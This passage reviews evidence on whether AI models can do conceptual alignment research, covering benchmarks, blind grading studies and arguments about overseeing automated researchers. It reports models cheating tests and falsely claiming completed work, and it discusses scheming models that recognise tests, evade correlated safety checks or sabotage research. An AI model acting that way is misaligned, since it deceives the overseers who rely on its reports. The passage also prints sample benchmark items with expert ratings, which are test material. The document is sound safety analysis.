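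The scarcity of reported AI contributions is weak evidence that models can't do conceptual alignment work. LessWrong's rules let authors use a model's arguments without disclosing it, and readers' dislike of AI writing gives them a reason to keep quiet. One LessWrong user assumes everybody writes with AI and no longer considers it worth mentioning. Authors may also not know whether an idea was theirs or the model's if it emerged gradually over a long conversation. When a post is mostly unmarked AI text, LessWrong's AI-text detector may reject it before anyone evaluates its argument.

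A modest number of real contributions could therefore go unrecorded. Suppose models had supplied the main argument of 20 alignment posts, and each author had a 5% chance of saying so clearly. The chance that none would is about 36% (0.95^20). Nobody knows the true disclosure rate. If it were much higher, the lack of reports would be stronger evidence that such contributions are rare.

Disclosed successes would also need careful reading. If an author asks a model for 50 objections and publishes the only good one, this shows that the model can produce a good objection, but a person still had to recognise it. LessWrong's moderators are considering letting authors attach the prompt that produced a marked block of AI-written text and show how much they edited the result. This would help readers work out who supplied the argument in the block, but not when a person writes out an argument that a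 model developed, because that text doesn't go in a marked block.

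## Tests of conceptual reasoning

Readers can seldom tell from researchers' accounts of their own work what a model contributed to an argument, so controlled tests are more informative. The most direct test so far is the Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI), which Cooper and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published in August 2026. They built it to measure reasoning on questions much like those Carlsmith calls conceptual.

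The index is a weighted average of three benchmarks. A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to the highest possible score.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Items in the index | Weight | Estimated ceiling | Points at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates objections to arguments | 1,461 | 60% | 85 | 51 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences that should fit together | 567 | 20% | 100 | 20 |
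| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions on decision theory | 407 | 20% | 100 | 20 |

The points in the last column add up to 91, the highest overall score Cooper and colleagues expect any model to reach. The LMCA ceiling is lower than the others because human ratings contain some noise that even a perfect judge of arguments couldn't predict.

### Rating objections to an argument

LMCA consists of 560 short texts that defend a position, with at least one objection to each. The model rates each objection on seven qualities, including how central the attacked point is to the position, how successful the attack is, whether the objection's claims are correct, and how good the objection is overall. According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100.

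The full dataset isn't public, but Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, printed a few examples from an earlier version. One position claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone, which many philosophers consider impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.

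The first objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. The objection is weak because the premise only states what Aunt Dahlia believes, which is a fact about her whatever the belief is about. The second objection is that the second premise is implicitly a moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same experts rated this objection 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 incorrectly rated the first objection 0.9 and described it as excellent.

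Someone who believes facts can establish moral conclusions could still accept these ratings. LMCA relies on this kind of agreement about arguments, which Carlsmith also observes among philosophers.

However, the correlation would not drop if a model rated every objection 0.2 too high. The score therefore shows whether a model can distinguish better objections from worse ones, but not whether it can identify when an argument is good enough to rely on.

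### Consistency and decision theory

ACCoRD tests whether a model's answers on conceptual topics are consistent with each other. Suppose a model puts the chance that a company will detect deception in its new system at 20%, and another copy of the model puts the chance that the company will detect it and delay the release at 30%. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen, so at least one answer must be wrong. Finding this error doesn't require knowing the true probability, which is very useful in a field that has no set of known correct answers to check against.

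A model generated nearly 14,000 such constraints, of 18 types, and the index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved themselves.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If the model had answered 2% and 1%, its answers would have been consistent, but both could still have been far too low. Consistency is also only loosely related to general ability. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that larger models don't always assign more consistent probabilities to related statements, and warns against concluding that they reason worse.

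Models' preferences are inconsistent too. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, describes an experiment with 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each statement clearly better than the one before, such as a growing number of lives saved. The researchers had models choose repeatedly between each statement and an unrelated alternative. A model with coherent values should choose the statement more often as it improves. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, compared with 10% for a model that had received only basic training on text. Lazar thinks models' values may be less coherent on subjects that their alignment training didn't cover, but he hasn't tested this yet.

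DTBench covers situations in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents, such as copies of it, will do. The best known is Newcomb's problem. A player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because that choice is strong evidence that the money is there. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the box.

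Philosophers disagree about which recommendation is right. Epoch AI notes that DTBench's 130 questions about views on this don't count towards the score. The 407 scored questions have objectively correct answers, which a second expert checked. A question about what a particular theory recommends, for instance, can have a correct answer even if nobody can show that the theory is right. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the scored questions right, compared with 40% for guessing.

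The benchmark that models have nearly mastered is the one with an answer key. It requires difficult abstract reasoning, but it is more like an exam than like the disputes central to conceptual alignment work.

### Scores up to August 2026

Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 73.6 (plus or minus 2.1), on August 10, 2026. That is about 17 points below the estimated ceiling. Models have nearly reached the ceiling on DTBench, so most of the remaining improvement has to come from LMCA and ACCoRD. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 without flattening. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will begin to saturate about a year after their announcement, and are very unsure when ACCoRD will. They publish newer scores on the project's website.

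The 2025 paper shows how weak earlier models were at judging arguments. It compared how a model ranked two objections to the same position with how Emery Cooper ranked them. The error was 0 if the orders matched, and otherwise it was the difference between her two ratings. Random answers had an average error of 0.173. A version of GPT-4 was hardly better than that, at 0.152, while GPT-5 scored 0.080. The poor performance of LLM judges in the 2024 study of research ideas may therefore not reflect what current models can do. However, predicting whether an untested experiment will work is a different task from finding a flaw in a finished argument.

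In 2025, models' rankings on LMCA also closely followed their general ability. The relationship was less close a year later. Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks, but not on the CRI. Some of these differences could be noise. In Fable 5's case, Opus 5 also answered the questions that Fable 5 refused.

Giving models extra time to think made little difference in 2025. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guessed that companies train this kind of thinking mostly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over well to conceptual questions.

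### How much depends on one researcher

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections in LMCA. The dataset contains 2,140 ratings, so at most 679 objections have a second rating and at least 782 have only one. If Cooper has an unusual view of what makes an objection good, a model could lose points for disagreeing with her even when it is right.

The researchers reply that other experts mostly agree with Cooper. In 2025 they compared her first ratings with those of three colleagues and of GPT-5, then the best model. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of it comes from the overall rating and half from the other qualities.

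| Second rater | Objections rated | Rater's error | GPT-5's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

They also had four to six people rate 52 objections independently, then discuss them for seven to eight hours. They told the raters to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument, not because others disagreed. Before the discussion, the raters differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, compared with 0.17 for GPT-5. Afterwards, they differed by 0.06 to 0.07. The comparison slightly favours the human raters, because each helped set the average.

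Three large disagreements remained: one about how to interpret a text, one about how convincing an intuitive example was, and one about whether the position already accounted for the objection. In another case, raters agreed closely on how strong an objection was even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. This supports the idea that people can judge arguments more reliably than conclusions.

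The agreement is good evidence that Cooper's ratings aren't arbitrary. But the raters worked together on the project and had similar interests, and Cooper and colleagues accept that a different group might have produced different results. The agreement also wouldn't reveal a mistake that all the raters made.

A model might also score well without following the arguments. In the 2025 version, language models wrote about half the objections, and these were disproportionately weak, while long objections by the researchers were almost always strong. The raters didn't see where an objection came from, but they could often tell from the style, and a model could presumably do the same.

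*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that training Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, on several hundred expert ratings closed about half the gap between it and Claude Opus 4.8 at ranking objections. The improvement persisted when the objections were reworded, so the model had learned more than the original wording. It could still have been using signs of quality that survive rewording, such as how specific an objection is. The result also suggests that models may be able to judge arguments better than they do when given only simple instructions.

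### Judging arguments and producing them

The CRI measures only part of the relevant skill. LMCA gives the model both the position and the objection, so it doesn't test whether the model would notice that an important objection is missing. A researcher assessing a safety argument has to find the objections without being given them.

Cooper and colleagues have a method for testing this other half, and hope to add it to the index. They give one model a position and have it write a new objection. A second model then rates the objection, following the experts' rules and using their ratings of existing objections to the same position as examples. They say the ratings are fairly accurate, but the announcement includes no figures.

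The ratings would need careful checking, because some models greatly overrate other models' arguments. In one set of tests, the human expert had rated 100 objections at 0.1 or lower. Before its training, Qwen3.6-27B gave scores of at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written objections and 10% of the human-written ones. Selection may explain part of this gap, since the dataset's creators had chosen some model-written objections specifically because LLM judges overrated them or disagreed about them. After training, Qwen3.6-27B gave none of the 100 objections a score that high.

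The obvious next step is to reward a model for writing objections that the trained judge rates highly. The researchers expect the model to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better. In the experiments on alignment failures, hidden benchmarks showed whether a high score carried over to new tests. For objections, experts would have to read the new ones and assess their quality.

Rating one objection well is also a much smaller task than carrying out a research project. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers February to March 2026, found that agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. Cooper and colleagues cite the report to support their claim that models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can check by experiment or mathematics. METR also found that agents were exceptionally strong on problems where they can try many approaches with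 little effort and easily verify their progress. It based this finding on its results from a test called MirrorCode and on publicly reported anecdotes.

This is consistent with the contrast between the rejected papers in the shadow evaluations and the successful work on alignment failures with benchmarks. It doesn't conflict with the rise in CRI scores, because an agent may be able to recognise a bad argument it is shown and still fail to notice during a long project that its own plan depends on one. The finding also concerns agents from early 2026, and CRI scores have continued to rise since.

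### Philosophers as blind graders

In a more demanding test, philosophers grade complete pieces of reasoning without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test of this kind. Each year from 2023 to 2025, a group that began with 16 philosophy scholars and students suggested questions they thought would best distinguish human answers from AI ones. Eleven philosophy professors each answered one question, and a language model answered all of them. The group then graded the anonymous answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, using criteria they had written together.

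| Year | Model | AI average | Human average | AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 | −0.60 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 | −0.07 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 | 0.44 |

In 2025, the model scored higher on every quality. It led 4.4 to 3.9 on rigour of argument, 4.1 to 3.7 on philosophical depth and 3.8 to 3.6 on originality. In interviews, however, the graders still described AI as poor at original thought. One complained that its answers always stay within the framework of the problem.

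The result is suggestive, but the study has weaknesses. Many of the graders were students, and Meng and colleagues report no significance tests. Participants received 40 yuan (less than $6) a year, so the professors had little reason to spend long on their answers. The human average rose by almost half a point, although the same eleven people wrote the answers each year. Easier questions or more generous grading may therefore explain part of the model's improvement, but not why it overtook the professors.

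*Discerning What Matters* (2025), which Lazar co-wrote, also used blind grading and had many more graders, but they weren't philosophers. Its second experiment compared six models with members of the public and professional philosophers on 12 new moral cases containing irrelevant details. When the task was to identify what mattered morally, the 586 graders significantly preferred the public's answers to those of three models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On older, published cases, no model had done worse than the public on any task.

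The graders didn't significantly prefer the philosophers' answers to the public's on any of the five tasks. Philosophers may have no advantage on everyday dilemmas, or untrained graders may not recognise one. If the second explanation is right, a study of conceptual alignment work would need expert graders.

Lazar reports that in a test of 1,000 generated cases, newer models coped much better with irrelevant details. He also discusses MoReBench, for which philosophers wrote detailed criteria for analysing moral cases. The best models' answers scored only about 60% to 70%, but no human had taken the test. When Lazar and a colleague had models write the criteria, the models' criteria scored as high as 89% against the experts' versions and were often less ambiguous. Lazar concludes that models can now match experts on short written cases, or could soon do so. But clear criteria can leave out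 the consideration that matters most, and philosophers did not grade the models' own arguments blind in either comparison.

Experts have rated models much higher in law, where answers also depend on judgement. In a study described by TaxProf Blog, 16 law professors made 2,918 blind comparisons of answers to students' questions about contracts, and preferred the models' answers to their colleagues' about 75% of the time. But explaining contract law to a student mostly requires applying established rules, while a conceptual researcher may have to decide what the rules should be.

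The closest case for full-length philosophy is an article that Claude mostly wrote, which the academic journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published knowing of Claude's role. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to a heavy-handed supervisor's work with a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts. The publication shows that a model can write most of an acceptable philosophy paper when an expert supplies the thesis and directs the work.

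Philosophers, including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, will soon judge a larger set of essays in the *AI Philosophy Competition*, which accepts entries until October 31, 2026. The essays must be mainly AI-generated, and entrants have to explain how they produced each one, which should make it easier to tell how much of the argument came from the model. Because the competition excludes essays written mainly by humans, the rankings alone can't show how the best entries compare with the work of human philosophers.

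## Arguments about whether success carries over to conceptual work

None of the studies so far gave an AI system a whole conceptual alignment project, so whether success on other tasks carries over to such work is still partly a matter of argument. Much of the published disagreement is about whether people could tell good conceptual work from bad if AI agents produced it.

### How honest research could mislead

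Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps check the next. People and agents study a new model and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the model is scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the risk looks low enough, the developer releases the model, which then helps assess its successor.

This plan could fail because the agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the new model. In the latter case, people would at least know that they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside and argue that the plan could go wrong even if no agent is scheming. Their argument has five steps:

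1. Before releasing a model, people need an overall safety assessment that estimates the risk accurately and shows that it is low.
2. Producing one involves hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. The assessment will therefore contain errors that nobody notices, and these will probably be harder to spot if AI agents do the research.
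4. People can't wait for experience to correct the errors, because the released model could cause a catastrophe first.
5. Agents must therefore do these tasks reliably the first time, and training them to win human approval isn't enough to achieve that.

The fuzzy tasks in step 2 include deciding what a test shows about a model's behaviour after release, combining the results of many tests, and choosing which research directions should get more resources. At first, people would do most of this. But agents also make judgements in work that looks straightforward. An agent that searches for misbehaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up each test and how to interpret an odd response. Any conclusions later drawn from the results depend on those decisions.

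The studies of research agents support this part of step 2. Chen and colleagues' agents improved benchmark scores, but people had to define each kind of misbehaviour and choose the benchmarks. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as good evidence, and they decided badly.

The claim that human judgement is flawed also has some support, since experts overrated AI proposals that did much worse once other researchers carried them out. Bowkis and colleagues give the older example of the ether, a substance that most 19th-century physicists believed light waves travelled through. Physicists gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 work. Researchers have been less successful at correcting their mistakes in fields where hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology.

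One reply is that human conceptual work has the same flaws. A developer that refuses AI help still has to decide whether its model is safe, and its researchers can also overlook a bad assumption. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, so their case against automation depends on the claim in the second half of step 3 that errors in AI research would be harder to spot. They give five reasons for that claim.

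| Reason | How it could hide errors | Closest evidence in the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation pressure | Training rewards work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain are the ones people miss | Claude Code's papers scored highest in Zhang and colleagues' study when the reviewer saw only the text, but 31% didn't match the code or results |
| Alien mistakes | Agents make errors that people wouldn't think to look for | Agent Laboratory usually chose the first four datasets on a list |
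| More correlated research | Agents with the same weights and training data make the same mistakes | Only one of Dietz's eight subagents reported a fault that affected most of his data |
| Research volume | People can't trace how so many results depend on each other | One system wrote 100 papers in 228 hours |
| Arguments people can't follow | Agents rely on concepts or patterns that people don't understand | None |

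Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an alien mistake in which an agent names a file "scheming\_test.py" and so reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would probably not do this, and a reviewer might not think to check the file names.

The evidence in the table shows that some of these problems exist, but not that they make AI errors harder to catch than human ones. Researchers could test that by giving the same reviewers human and AI papers with known errors and comparing how many errors they find in each. None of the studies described here did so.

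Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' figures on current models. When a coding task is impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of samples. Newer models may be more honest, as GPT-6 Astra was in Lee and colleagues' study. But a fall in the number of errors people find is reassuring only if they still find most of the errors.

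### Why ten clean tests may be worth only one

People can also reach a false conclusion by badly combining studies that contain no mistakes. If ten tests each miss a scheming model 20% of the time, the chance that all ten miss it is almost zero when they fail independently, but 20% when they fail in the same cases.

To see how much this matters for a safety assessment, suppose researchers start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming. All ten tests then come back clean, and the tests never raise false alarms. The chance that the model is scheming is now

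0.1 × m / (0.1 × m + 0.9)

where m is the chance that all ten tests would miss a scheming model.

| How the tests fail | m | Chance of scheming after ten clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.2^10, or about 0.0000001 | About 1 in 88 million |
| Independently, except for a 1% chance that all ten share a fatal blind spot | About 0.01 | About 1 in 900 |
| Always together | 0.2 | About 1 in 46 |

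If the tests always fail together, ten clean results are no more evidence than one. The middle row is probably closer to a real case. Almost all the remaining risk in that row comes from the 1% chance of a shared blind spot. The tests can't measure that chance, so somebody has to estimate it by argument, for example by considering how likely it is that the model can recognise every test.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how models acquire their character. A reader could spot that link, but others are harder to find. They point out that a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are. For example, three papers could each have a 50% chance of being wrong, with four equally likely outcomes in which either exactly one paper is wrong or all three are. Any two of the papers look unrelated, since both are wrong 25% of the time,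 as they would be if they were independent. But all three are wrong 25% of the time, instead of the 12.5% expected if they were independent.

Links can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed models couldn't do this becomes unreliable at once.

People might protect themselves by trusting AI research less. If they know that many AI-written papers contain errors but can't tell which, they could treat a thousand such papers like ten good human ones. The developer would lose much of the speed it hoped to gain from automation but wouldn't become overconfident. This would help somewhat, but discounting each paper separately isn't enough. Suppose people let each paper multiply their odds that a model is safe by only 1.1. If they treated the papers as independent, a hundred papers would still multiply those odds by about 14,000 (1.1^100).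 The discount has to apply to the papers as a group, so people still need to know how the papers depend on one another.

Using models from different companies may help catch errors. In Fujimura's study, Claude Opus 5.5 found faults in the interpretation of research by an OpenAI model. But Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also from different companies, proposed similar ideas. Human reviewers also share biases, as the physicists who believed in the ether did, so having many reviewers doesn't guarantee that errors are caught either.

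Bowkis and colleagues discuss several partial remedies. Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies have proposed representing the links between pieces of evidence as a network of probabilities. An agent could also pick out a few key papers so that people have fewer links to consider, but they would then have to trust its choice.

A more ambitious proposal would have one agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from those studies alone, and its accuracy would show how much information the studies had kept. People could check a handful of studies more carefully than thousands. But the score would reward the new studies for matching the original papers, even where those papers all share a mistake.

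### Claims that are unsafe to test

Charlie Griffin addresses step 4 in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. Griffin argues that agents may learn to do capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful or useful, sooner than alignment research because capabilities results are safer to test.

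The most direct tests are often the most dangerous. Giving a new drug to patients reveals more than adding it to cells in a dish, but it can kill them. Griffin applies this to a company that trains an AI system to make money. The company could have the system manage a simulated trading account, then a real one, and finally try to raise the value of a whole business by any legal means. Each test is more direct than the last and carries more financial and legal risk, but the company could probably survive a few failures.

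Even fuzzy work in business or capabilities research eventually gets some feedback of this kind. A document about a company's culture is hard to judge, but its effects may show up in profits. A good idea for improving a model should eventually raise benchmark scores. Alignment has no equivalent, because the direct test would be to release a superintelligence that might be misaligned. Safer tests, such as asking people whether the research looks good, may not measure what matters.

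If this difference persists while AI systems speed up AI research, capabilities could advance faster than alignment. Automated alignment research might then fail even if the alignment problem is solvable. Griffin contributed substantially to Bowkis and colleagues' paper, so their agreement doesn't represent two independent opinions.

How worrying this is depends on how far lessons from today's models apply to much more capable ones, and on whether models improve gradually. If models improve gradually, developers can try a method on each new generation before the stakes rise much further. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that automated alignment researchers will probably develop through many small improvements to existing models, which would let developers adapt their safeguards along the way.

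The experiments on measurable alignment problems give direct but mixed evidence on the first of these questions. Chen and colleagues' methods still worked on larger models. But the best method in Wen and colleagues' study did much worse on code, and another leading method made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

Gradual progress also provides little protection against behaviour that starts suddenly. A model may behave well in every test until it can tell that it is being tested, and a small improvement in capability could make that possible.

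### Judging the work and judging how it was produced

Carlsmith is more hopeful. In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he asks whether AI systems could do alignment research as well as the best human experts. That is a lower bar than vastly superhuman research, and work at that level would be easier to check. To solve the alignment problem without AI, human researchers would have to be able to recognise good alignment research.

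Carlsmith sees a gap in this reasoning. Experts who assess a colleague's work usually have good evidence that the colleague was trying to get the right answer. They may not have such evidence about an AI system, which may have learned to write what its graders like, so they might need to examine its paper more closely than a colleague's.

He therefore distinguishes between evaluating work and evaluating the process that produced it. A reader can judge a string theory textbook by following its arguments, or by considering the reputation of the professors who wrote it and how it was reviewed. Most judgements combine the two. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one. A superintelligent suspect could invent one easily, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

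People can use AI systems to help evaluate the work itself, an approach known as scalable oversight. They can divide a difficult question into smaller ones, have two AI systems argue opposite sides, or train a model to imitate expert judgement. Carlsmith isn't sure how much these methods can help. He doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could assess a new result in string theory, even with AI systems debating it for them.

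Researchers can evaluate the process by studying how a model's behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. If graders can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, researchers can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. A good result is some evidence that the model's ability will also extend to level 3. Researchers can also look inside the model for signs of attempted deception.

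Carlsmith proposes automating experimental alignment research before conceptual work, because experiments make mistakes easier to find. Agents could then run a large number of tests of methods for checking conceptual work. For example, they could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI help lets people find the ones they had missed. They could also train a model on information up to a certain date and check its forecasts of later events, or simulate a society and have models predict what happens in it.

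This argument depends on several premises, and the studies provide evidence on only some of them. One premise is that agents can do experimental alignment research as well as top experts. So far, agents have done well when a benchmark supplied the goal and badly on the two open questions in the shadow evaluations. Newer models met more of the requirements in Lee and colleagues' study, but people set those requirements.

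Another premise is that experiments can improve how people or models evaluate conceptual work. In one small but encouraging example, training made Qwen3.6-27B much better at ranking objections. The researchers could measure this because they had expert ratings to compare with. It is still unknown how much such training helps on arguments that experts can't judge well.

Carlsmith is also cautiously optimistic that people can build an expert-level alignment researcher without first making major conceptual advances that nobody can test. None of the studies provides evidence about whether this is possible. His argument also assumes that the agents aren't scheming, or that people can detect scheming or get good work from the agents despite it. A scheming agent could do good work on the tasks people can check while sabotaging the rest.

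### Where the two positions conflict

Bowkis and colleagues discuss the same two approaches and find unsolved problems in both. Nobody can directly measure whether a model's skill has carried over to a task that nobody can grade. They imagine an agent that must design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. Its developers can't grade such designs well, so they train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests measure honesty poorly, the agent may become excellent at predicting their results without learning to design a better test.

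They also think that models' success at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, proves little. People can usually tell whether a text is well written, so developers can train models on those judgements. That doesn't work for tasks where people's judgements are systematically wrong.

Dividing a question into smaller ones also leaves some difficult judgements. For example, researchers often train a small model to misbehave in a particular way and study how to detect the behaviour. Experts may then disagree about how relevant the result is to a much more capable model. The answers to the smaller questions are also probabilities that depend on each other, whereas existing methods rely on answers being easy to combine, as in a deductive argument.

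Despite these objections, the two sides would run similar experiments. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing oversight methods on questions that specialists find easy to judge and other people don't. They also suggest using research projects that people completed after a model's training data ended, so the right answer is known but the model hasn't seen it. In another proposed test, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would look for them with AI help.

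If non-specialists with AI help regularly reached the specialists' conclusions, including on collections of linked evidence, Carlsmith's hopes would look much more reasonable. It would still be uncertain whether the same methods work on questions the specialists get wrong.

### Is checking an argument easier than finding one?

Some people in the alignment field doubt that current models are good enough at conceptual reasoning to automate conceptual alignment work. They think alignment requires a person or model to find the right concepts for an unfamiliar problem and then apply them precisely in every case. They don't expect training on philosophy books to be enough, partly because someone would have to recognise which books are well reasoned.

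Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen steadily, which counts against a blanket claim that models can't reason this way. As early as April 2025, Carlsmith thought the best models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. But the index doesn't test whether a model would notice that a problem needs a different concept, which these critics consider the most important ability.

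Perhaps the models don't have to be very reliable if people can recognise a good argument that they couldn't have found themselves. Leike said in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours that evaluating is easier than generating for many tasks, including alignment research. Mathematics has many clear examples, since a proof that took years to find can often take a reader only an afternoon to follow.

The difficulty of checking an AI system's conceptual work depends on the claim being checked. A reader can check a claim that a safety argument uses "honest" in two different senses by comparing the two passages. To confirm a claim that the argument has no serious flaw, the reader has to search for flaws, which may take as long as it would have without the system. A decision to release a model depends on claims that there are no serious flaws.

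The studies fit this distinction fairly well. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers identified several faults that the original authors later confirmed, although the agents mostly responded with caveats. When agents had to confirm that their own work was complete, as in Lee and colleagues' study, their checks were usually too lenient, but a separate reviewer might have been stricter.

In his more recent post, Leike reports that Claude writes almost all the research code and reads most of the transcripts that researchers used to read themselves. Starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models have also passed the brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team uses. That is encouraging, but the interview only tests how good ideas sound before anyone has carried them out. Leike thinks that fuzzy tasks, such as judging which research is worth doing, might become the bottleneck.

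### Leaving the conceptual part to people

Developers could avoid many of these problems by assigning experiments to agents and conceptual work to people. Chen et al. and Dietz took a similar approach in their more successful projects.

The division is hard to maintain, though, because experimental work requires small judgements throughout. When Claude turned Dietz's idea into an experiment, it had to decide which of the idea's implications to test. A person who checked every such decision would lose much of the time the agent saved. Many of the decisions probably matter little, but working out which ones matter also takes judgement.

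Leaving part of the work to people also limits how much automation can speed up research. If conceptual work takes 20% of researchers' time on a project and agents do everything else instantly, the project finishes at most five times faster. The gain would be smaller if the agents produced many more results for people to interpret. This might be fast enough if capabilities research were also limited by human work, but Griffin and Carlsmith both worry that it won't be.

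Carlsmith suggests that people could review research while the agents continue working, and step in only when they find a problem. The agents would lose little time, but reviewers would have to notice problems before other research relies on them. He also considers it extremely important to be able to slow the development of more capable AI, because even excellent automated researchers might not finish the work in time.
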